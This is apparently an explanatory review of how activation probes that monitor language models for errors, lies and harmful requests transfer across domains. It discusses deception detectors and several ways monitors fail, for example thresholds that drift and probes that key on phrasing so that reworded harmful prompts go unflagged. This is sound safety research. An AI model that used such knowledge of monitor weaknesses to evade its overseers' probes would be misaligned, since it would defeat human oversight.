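# Why some activation monitors keep working in new domains and others fail

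## How an activation monitor is built and how its transfer is measured

An activation monitor takes a language model's internal states as input and flags them when they resemble states that accompanied something unwanted in earlier examples, such as a factual error, a request for help with a cyberattack, or a lie. The usual alternative is to have a second language model check every exchange, which can double the cost of running the system. A monitor is far cheaper because the model already computes its internal states as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed such monitors against misuse. That work informed the monitors now running in public versions of Gemini.

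A monitor is trained on labelled examples and then applied to text that differs from them. Some monitors still work on the new text, while others score almost perfectly on data like their training data but do no better than guessing elsewhere.

### From text to flag

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the activation that most monitors take as input. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, each activation has 3,584 numbers.

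The commonest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s(h) = \theta^\top h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\theta$ is the vector of weights and $b$ is the constant. The direction of $\theta$ is called the probe direction, and the score $s$ increases as the activation extends further along it. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, maps the score to a value between 0 and 1.

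The weights come from logistic regression. A researcher runs $N$ examples through the model and stores each activation $h_i$ with a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for one class (say, harmful) and $-1$ for the other. The fitting procedure then looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i\,s(h_i))\bigr)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when scores fall on the wrong side of zero. The second term keeps the weights small to reduce overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The language model does not change. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

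The builder of a probe first has to choose which activations it reads. Azizian and colleagues tried the last layer and a layer three quarters of the way up, reading either the token that ends the answer or the one before it. The Gemini probes read a layer from the middle of the model at every token, which produces many scores for one text. A pooling rule then combines these into a single score. It may take the mean, which weights every token equally, the maximum, which uses only the highest-scoring token, the last token's score, or an average whose weights the probe learns.

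The last component is the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. A common method is to set it so that only 1% or 5% of a set of harmless texts score above it. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data (examples kept out of training). They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are very rare. Either way, the threshold depends on the scores of one particular collection of text.

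### Why a good ranking can come with a bad threshold

Researchers usually summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding but the quantity is simple. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. Take six prompts, three of them harmful, and a threshold of 1.0 (the scores are invented):

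| Prompt | Harmful? | Score at home | Score in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| B | yes | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| C | yes | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| D | no | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| E | no | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| F | no | −1.0 | 0.8 |

The three harmful and three harmless prompts form nine pairs. In the original domain, the harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The threshold flags A and B and no harmless prompts. In the new domain, every score is 1.8 higher. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but the old threshold now flags all three harmful prompts and two of the three harmless ones. If every score had dropped by 1.8 instead, the monitor would have flagged nothing, and the AUROC would still have been 0.89.

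A monitor's false-alarm rate can rise sharply even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with a publicly released update and kept the prompts the same. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any case. False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine cases in the first phase of the study, but in only two of nine in the second, which used other kinds of update and a different input format.

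A change of input can also raise the false alarm rate when the threshold stays fixed. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a probe for each of 20 areas of regulation and tested it on the other 19. Average AUROC hardly fell, from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave a median of 7% in the new areas, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile of cases. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions. With those thresholds, the same linear probes flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model.

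An operator can correct a drifted threshold without new harmful examples by scoring harmless text from the new setting and resetting the threshold, but the monitor may then catch fewer attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with real users' prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to roughly its target, but the share of attacks caught, averaged over twelve families of attack, fell from 95% to 71% on one model and from 77% to 40% on another. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch many cases at a strict threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that combined activations with outwardly observable signals had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at its 5% false-alarm setting. Most published transfer results are AUROCs, which measure whether the ranking carried over. A working monitor needs a good ranking, because no threshold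 can make up for a failed one, but a good ranking is far from sufficient.

### The transfer matrix

To measure transfer, researchers train one monitor on each of several datasets and test every monitor on every dataset, which produces a table called a transfer matrix. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) gives a complete transfer matrix for monitors that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Rows show the training domain, columns show the test domain, and each cell is an AUROC averaged over five models. These monitors read the activity of individual neurons inside the layers rather than the residual stream, but the layout is the same for any kind of monitor.

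| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
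| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The diagonal holds the home scores. The transfer gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells. With $D$ domains and $T_{ij}$ for the score of monitor $i$ on domain $j$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} T_{ii} - \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} T_{ij}$$

In this matrix the two means are 0.783 and 0.563, so the gap is 0.220.

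A single gap doesn't show how much transfer varies between pairs of domains. Monitors trained on law and on science transfer to each other fairly well (AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722), while most other pairs score close to chance. Averaging over models also removes variation. On Nemotron-Mini-4B, the monitor trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, a strongly reversed ranking. Some of the individual results come from small test sets, the smallest with 26 examples, so a single extreme result is less reliable than the overall pattern.

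The measured loss in transfer depends on the baseline. The monitor trained on general questions scores 0.861 on general questions and 0.510 on code, a loss of 0.351. But the monitor trained on code scores only 0.585 there, so training on the wrong domain accounts for 0.075 of the loss, and the rest reflects how hard the code task is for any monitor of this kind. Azizian and colleagues report their results in this second way, as the difference from a probe trained on the target task. The reverse problem arises when a monitor is weak in its own domain, because its score then has little room to fall. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tests a probe for grammatical agreement in seventeen languages. In four of them, the probe was at or below chance in its own language, so its transfer scores can't be interpreted.

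### What changes when the domain changes

The six domains in the matrix above differ in topic, task and format all at once, so we can't tell which of these differences caused a low score in a cell. For example, the general set consists of trivia questions, while the task in the financial set is to identify the sentiment of a phrase, and the task in the code set is to decide whether a program has a security hole.

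Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured some of these changes separately. They started from 500 medical exam questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. Probes trained on the textbook versions lost about 0.10 AUROC on the other styles. Probes trained on some medical specialties lost only about 0.03 on the rest. On two other collections of medical questions, the losses were 0.12 and 0.21, although the subject was still medicine. A change of topic in the ordinary sense, from one specialty to another, therefore had the smallest effect. Question format did not explain the 0.21 loss, as a test that rewrote those questions in the original format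 showed. Other features of the dataset, such as how its wrong answers were written, may have caused it.

In some settings, a probe's accuracy can depend largely on task format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that separated types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. This correction is severe because, when each type of reasoning comes from its own dataset, removing what the dataset predicts removes every difference between the types. Even so, the perfect score was not evidence that the probe detected anything about reasoning.

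Transfer can also vary with input length and language. At the same threshold, the simplest Gemini probe, a linear one that averages over tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long inputs. Across the 272 ordered language pairs in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, transfer accuracy fell as the grammatical distance between the two languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66.

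Some transfer tests change the behaviour but keep the text's style and subject much the same. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on short factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and tests them on ten datasets in which a model deceives in various richer situations. A probe that has learned to detect one kind of deception may not detect another, even when the text is similar.

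Finally, the monitored model can change while every input stays fixed, as in Shire and Kim's tests. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes and then altered the two models they monitored. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with drops of that size in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

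A claim that a monitor "generalises" means little unless it specifies what changed. A probe that works across medical specialties may still fail on long inputs, and one that keeps working after the model is quantized may fail after fine-tuning.

### What the monitor is supposed to detect

Monitors also differ in what they detect, and four of these targets are easy to confuse because they can all appear in the same conversation.

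Experts can label a request as harmful from its text, and the label is the same whichever model receives the request. Labeling an answer as wrong requires comparing the model's output with the facts. Azizian and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues, and Vaddi and Vaddi all train on labels of whether the model's output is correct. A model can be wrong because it lacks the relevant information, for instance about an event that took place after its training data ended. There is then no reason to expect its activations to mark the statement as false.

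The third target is a statement that the model represents as false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls this a knowing falsehood. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: clear proof in the conversation, such as the output of a tool the model has just used; the model asserting it once a pressure to say otherwise is removed; or training that required the model to absorb the fact. By this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model is mistaken about the world. The text alone may not be enough to label a statement, because two models can use identical words to deny having a certain hidden goal when only one of them is lying.

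Intending to deceive is different from saying something false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model playing a character in a story may state falsehoods without that aim, and a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may only be carrying out a learned reflex. A model can also mislead with statements that are all true, a case Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude from their target. According to *AgentDecept* (2026), deception depends on what an agent observed, what it represented and the context in which it spoke, so a probe for factual truth has a different target from a probe for deception, even where their scores agree.

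If a probe trained on wrong answers scores low on a test set that contains lies, the probe may be fragile, or it may still detect wrong answers as well as before while the test measures whether it detects lies.

### The central puzzle

When a monitor fails in a new domain, the model's activations there usually still contain the information it needs, though sometimes they seem to lack it, as with the four languages above. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on the target task separated right from wrong answers well, while probes trained on the other tasks did much worse on the same activations. Duan found that after a model was fine-tuned, new probes trained on its activations recovered most of the performance that the frozen probes had lost. A linear probe can still find the distinction, but along a different direction from the one the old probe learned. We therefore need to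 explain why training in one domain so often finds a direction that works only in that domain, and why it sometimes finds one that also works in others.

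## Train on one task, test on another: errors and false statements

Research on this question up to 2024 mostly used short true or false statements, and its results conflicted. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier probe on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it on statements about six subjects, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a seventh. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, which suggested that the probe had picked up something general about truth. But when they negated the science statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell from about 82% to around 40%, which is below chance. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got better transfer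 by training on statements together with their opposites and by using larger models. On the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers distinguished correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones with more than 95% accuracy. *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 response to the negation failure, reports a classifier with 94% accuracy on simple statements.

More recent studies have mostly turned to mistakes that models make themselves, and to transfer between whole tasks as well as between topics.

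### Probes for wrong answers transfer between similar tasks

Azizian and colleagues had three models answer questions from seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general factual questions, while TriviaQA and SQuAD supply a passage to read with each question. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP simple arithmetic, and GSM8K longer word problems. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA transferred to one another. Probes for biology and arithmetic did not transfer in this way, and training on the other six tasks together still worked less well than training on the task itself.

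A stricter threshold did not make up for this. Azizian and colleagues aimed to approve at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task absent from training. With the default threshold, the probes approved 34% on average, but the 80th percentile was 69%. The most cautious calibration method lowered the average to 9%, but it also cut the share of right answers approved from 52% to 24%.

In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested probes on both new datasets and new tasks. They trained the probes on activations from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, read just before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be wrong. One task used nine datasets of medical questions, and the other used five datasets in which the answer is a phrase from a supplied passage.

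| Change | Medical questions | Finding a phrase in a passage |
|---|---|---|
| None (same collection) | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| Another collection, same task | 0.558 | 0.709 |

Probes trained on one task and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.500 in one direction and 0.489 in the other, which is no better than guessing. The probes therefore lost part of their signal when the collection changed and all of it when the task changed, though the medical probes had little signal to begin with.

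Other results within a single kind of task are similar. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on TriviaQA and tests them on other factual questions. On Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC of the best probe, a small neural network, fell from 0.81 on TriviaQA to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.65 on PopQA. Probes transfer poorly between factual recall and mathematics, but they can transfer well within mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a chain of mathematical reasoning will end in a correct answer. When trained on GSM8K, it worked almost as well on the competition problems in OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench. The gap was slightly larger in the other direction.

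Some apparent transfer failures may occur because the activations lack the information a probe needs. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes using only activations from the question. A direction learned from trivia did not predict success on GSM8K, but none of the methods tested predicted it well. Before a model starts a calculation, its activations may hold little information about whether the calculation will go wrong, in which case no probe could do much better.

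How well a probe transfers depends on the model as well as the pair of tasks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the same three datasets for three small models and measures how far each probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. For Llama, the average margin was 18.9 percentage points when probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 when they were tested on another. For Gemma and Qwen, probes tested on another dataset were less accurate on average than always guessing the more common label.

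### Cosine similarity and sparse probes

Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes themselves. The cosine similarity of two probe directions measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1^\top\theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two probes' directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

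Azizian and colleagues describe the low-similarity pairs as nearly orthogonal (at right angles) and call the misalignment the cause of the failures, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so two probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would have a good deal in common. The correlation also doesn't show that misalignment causes the failures. For instance, a shared question format could make two datasets' probes point in similar directions and also make transfer easier.

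A second comparison used sparse probes. The training penalty described earlier, $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, keeps all the weights small. If the penalty is instead $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, many weights become exactly zero, and the rest show which coordinates of the activation the probe uses. This change did not reduce accuracy. For most pairs of tasks, the coordinates used by the two probes overlapped by less than 15%, but for TriviaQA and Natural Questions the overlap was above 30%.

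Nearly disjoint coordinates may be weaker evidence than they seem that errors on different tasks leave different traces in the model. When several coordinates carry much the same information, the sparsity penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. Two sparse probes for the same task might therefore also use different coordinates. We need to know how large this effect is before drawing strong conclusions from the differences between tasks, and the study of "hallucination neurons" measured it for its own monitors.

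### Hallucination neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network made up of thousands of units called neurons. For a given token, neuron $j$ computes a single number $a_j$ and adds the vector $a_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. Vaddi and Vaddi gave each neuron the score

$$c_j = a_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert$$

which reflects how much the neuron contributes to the residual stream. They then trained a sparse classifier on the scores of all the neurons in a model to predict wrong answers. The neurons with non-zero weights are the hallucination neurons. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions.

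All five models showed the transfer gap in the previous section's matrix. The gap averaged 0.220 and ranged from 0.160 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 on Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different sets of hallucination neurons.

But the selected neurons also vary when the domain stays the same. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds and compared the resulting sets by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.467. For two sets of the same size, this means that about 36% of the neurons in each set change with the seed alone. Finding different neurons in law and in finance is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it would be if the sets stayed the same across seeds. This instability doesn't explain the drop in AUROC, though, because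 the classifiers still predicted errors well in most of the domains they were trained on.

The neurons also seem to mark errors more than cause them. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the neurons to zero in three of the models, the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The mixture of tasks in the matrix is a larger problem, because a "wrong answer" means something different in each domain:

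| Domain | What the model has to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Answer a trivia question | Free text |
| Legal | Identify the holding of a court case | One of five options |
| Financial | Classify the sentiment of a phrase | One of three classes |
| Science | Answer a school science question | One of four options |
| Moral | Judge an everyday action | One of two classes |
| Code | Decide whether a program has a security flaw | One of two classes |

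Law and science transferred to each other better than any other pair of domains. On Mistral-7B, the AUROCs were 0.873 from law to science and 0.845 from science to law, close to the scores when training and testing on the same domain. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains require structured logical inference. However, they are also the only two domains with multiple-choice questions. On the same model, the legal and science monitors had AUROCs of 0.351 and 0.393 on the trivia questions, which require free-text answers. These results are consistent with both explanations, shared reasoning and shared format.

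The same pair of domains can also give opposite results on different models. Monitors trained on law and tested on moral judgement had an AUROC of 0.256 on Phi-3.5-mini and 0.779 on Nemotron-Mini-4B. This difference suggests that transfer depends on more than the kind of knowledge involved.

### Code monitors that work on a second benchmark

Monitors for errors in code work better when the task stays the same. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, had four models write programs and labelled each program by whether it passed the benchmark's tests. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic problems, while BigCodeBench problems require calls to software libraries. The monitors read the activations of one or two tokens, such as the last token of the program, and used an ensemble of decision trees instead of a linear probe. Klassert also gave the models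 the BigCodeBench problems in two formats, a short instruction and a longer prompt laid out like those in LiveCodeBench. The scores below are averaged over the four models.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after transfer | AUROC when trained on the target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, short prompts | 0.611 | 0.677 | 0.066 |
| LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, matching prompts | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.033 |
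| BigCodeBench, short prompts | LiveCodeBench | 0.769 | 0.877 | 0.108 |
| BigCodeBench, matching prompts | LiveCodeBench | 0.804 | 0.877 | 0.073 |

On average, every transfer scored well above chance, and monitors kept most of their signal in the two transfers to LiveCodeBench. Even monitors trained on BigCodeBench score low on it, so the small losses in the first two rows are less impressive. Klassert reports the best of six token choices for each model and direction, which makes every score in the table somewhat optimistic.

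This study presented the same BigCodeBench problems in two prompt formats. Matching the format to LiveCodeBench halved the transfer loss in one direction and cut it by about a third in the other. The models wrote different programs for the two formats, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that part of the apparent difference between the benchmarks comes from prompt format.

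Changing the subject of the programs mattered less. Klassert held out one area of programming at a time, such as networking or cryptography, and trained on the rest of BigCodeBench. Averaged over seven areas, the change in AUROC was between −0.020 and +0.022, depending on the model.

These results don't contradict those of Vaddi and Vaddi, whose code monitors neither worked well in the domain they were trained on nor transferred to others, because the two studies used very different coding tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi's model had to judge whether someone else's program was secure, whereas Klassert's models wrote the programs themselves.

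### From plain statements to questions and answers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on short factual statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on other tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tests covered TriviaQA and MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects. Other tests used questions about a supplied passage, and summaries that were either faithful to an article or not. They report that the probes carried over to all of these. On MMLU, the probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. The factual statements are much easier than the exam questions. One possible reason for the higher AUROC is that the model can't reliably answer many exam questions, so its activations don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and training on those examples adds noise.

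Bao and colleagues also revisited the failure on negated statements. Using eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic on Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four on Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's result was due more to the model than to the probing method. However, they set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The trend across models still agrees with Marks and Tegmark's findings, and it helps explain why early studies on different models reached opposite conclusions.

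The probes also did more than learn the facts in their training data. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

### What a transfer matrix leaves open

A transfer matrix shows which pairs of datasets a monitor's ranking transfers between. High scores on the diagonal, where the monitor is trained and tested on the same dataset, also confirm that the activations contain a usable signal. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), newly fitted monitors separated correct from incorrect examples on every dataset, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The study therefore attributes failed transfer to a mismatch between the directions learned on different datasets.

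But a mismatch of directions can have several causes. Vaddi and Vaddi list three possible explanations for their matrix: models may store knowledge from different domains in different neurons, they may use different reasoning processes, or their confidence may be miscalibrated in different ways. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Differences in answer format are a fourth possibility, and all four would produce the same low scores off the diagonal.

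A strongly reversed ranking is more informative than a score near 0.5, because the monitor must be using a feature that correlates with the label in both datasets but in opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability Llama-2-70B assigns to a statement's text had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for statements about cities, but −0.63 for their negated versions, since the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on some sets of true and false statements and worse than chance on others. A probe that seems to detect truth could fail on negations for the same reason. The matrix would show the reversal, but researchers would need a further experiment to identify text probability as the cause.

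### Wrong answers and false statements as different targets

The best transfer results above come mainly from probes for false statements, and the worst from probes for wrong answers. This may be because the two kinds of probe detect different things. Marks and Tegmark separate the truth of a statement from correct question answering, and they chose statements about facts their models had very likely learned. If a model represents "Rome is in France" as false, it could do so the same way in a quiz or an essay. When a model answers a question wrongly, it often lacks the relevant knowledge. A probe then has to rely on signs of trouble, such as an unfamiliar name or an uncertain step in a calculation, and those signs depend on the task.

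The forum study *How well do truth probes generalise?* offers some support. It uses 18 datasets, including film reviews, news topics and statements about cities, all with the same 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. For the review and news datasets, the prompt ends with one possible answer, such as that a passage's sentiment is positive, and the label records whether that answer is right, so sentiment classification becomes a question of whether a statement is true. The study evaluates about 1,500 probes. Of those in the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. The most successful one recovered 92.8% on average. By contrast, Vaddi and Vaddi's monitors, which predicted whether the model had misclassified sentiment, had AUROCs between 0.494 and 0.602 in other domains.

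This comparison is suggestive at best, because the models, monitors and measures all differ. The forum study's measure also inflates scores on hard datasets. If the best probe is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, random guessing is right 50% of the time and so recovers 83% of the best probe's accuracy.

Bao and colleagues tested this more directly by applying a probe trained on statements to a model's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B produced 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.29% of all the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were right. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones. So false statements and wrong answers have something in common inside the model, but the probe still accepted nearly two thirds of the errors. We would expect this if a model represents some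 of its mistakes as false but not others.

Still, the difference in targets can't fully explain these failures. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements even though the target, factual truth, had not changed. In the forum study, the datasets clustered by source paper, and each of the three papers used its own prompt style. Probes for wrong answers do transfer between similar tasks, as they did between GSM8K and OlympiadBench and between the two code benchmarks.

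*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) adds a case in which the label doesn't depend on the model's performance. Its probes detect questions that have no answer, and their average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset. Between two sets of unanswerable mathematics problems, transfer AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across all six models tested. But probes trained on questions to which nobody knows the answer had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. The probes seem to have learned the particular reason why their training questions had no answer, even though "unanswerable" means the same thing in every dataset. A target that is independent of the task makes transfer possible, but a probe can still learn a task-specific sign of that target if the sign is enough to fit the training labels.

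## Rewriting the text to find out what a monitor reads

Researchers can find out which difference between two datasets makes a monitor fail by changing only one property of a set of texts. If a probe's scores change when only the wording or layout changes, the probe relies on a surface cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what we want to detect.

### Harmful requests and their sentence form

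In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this method to probes for harmful requests. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and read the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chatbots, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. They were also tested on two other collections of harmful requests. Depending on the model and training set, they flagged 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

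To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a classifier on counts of words and short word sequences instead of activations. When trained and tested on the same collections, it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the last token's activation contains little information about the rest of the prompt, also reached 94% to 98%. Shallow features were enough to solve the training task, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a probe detects harm.

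But this doesn't show that the probes and the word counts used the same features. A better test compares them on text with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate and a word-count classifier was 83% accurate. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. The probe lost about a third of its accuracy, but it still used something that the word counts missed.

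In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in prompts with harmless content and kept the sentence structure. For example, GPT-4o turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on "instructional patterns", the characteristic phrasing of each harmful dataset.

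The experiment varies content and phrasing, which makes four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts flagged for AdvBench and HarmBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

| Content | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all | Not tested |
| Harmless | 64–79% | 0–17% |

The bottom row shows that phrasing matters a great deal. The untested combination, paraphrased harmful requests, matters just as much, because a probe that passed every paraphrase would give the same numbers in the other three cells. This is a real possibility, since most harmful prompts with unfamiliar phrasing got through on HarmBench. "Accuracy recovers" therefore means only that the false alarms stopped, and we don't know whether the probes would catch a paraphrased harmful request.

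The training data may explain the transfer failures. Wang and colleagues describe Alpaca as an instruction-following dataset, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. If most harmful training prompts are questions and most harmless ones are commands, a probe can classify them almost perfectly by detecting questions. It would then miss harmful commands, which seem to make up most of AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but adding harmless questions to the training data would be an easy way to check it. They already worked with two collections of such questions, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, but did not train on them for the transfer tests.

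The same confound affects the test of alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". They may have reacted to the word "kill" or to the "How to" form, and the test didn't include a matching set of prompts with the same form but no alarming words.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of every dataset correctly. This suggests that the probes missed a distinction that was available to them, but a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, and the probes read activations from prompts without that question.

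### A shifted threshold or a lost ranking

Each new dataset in these transfer tests contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts on the correct side of a fixed threshold. Low accuracy could therefore occur because all the scores shifted, as in the earlier example of six prompts, or because the monitor failed to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

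Combining two of the datasets partly settles the matter. Let $t$ be the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that it flags. If a harmful prompt is above the threshold and a harmless one below it, the probe has ranked that pair correctly. In the opposite case it has ranked the pair wrongly. For the remaining pairs, both prompts are on the same side and we can't tell. The AUROC must therefore satisfy

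$$t(1-f)\;\le\;\text{AUROC}\;\le\;1-f(1-t)$$

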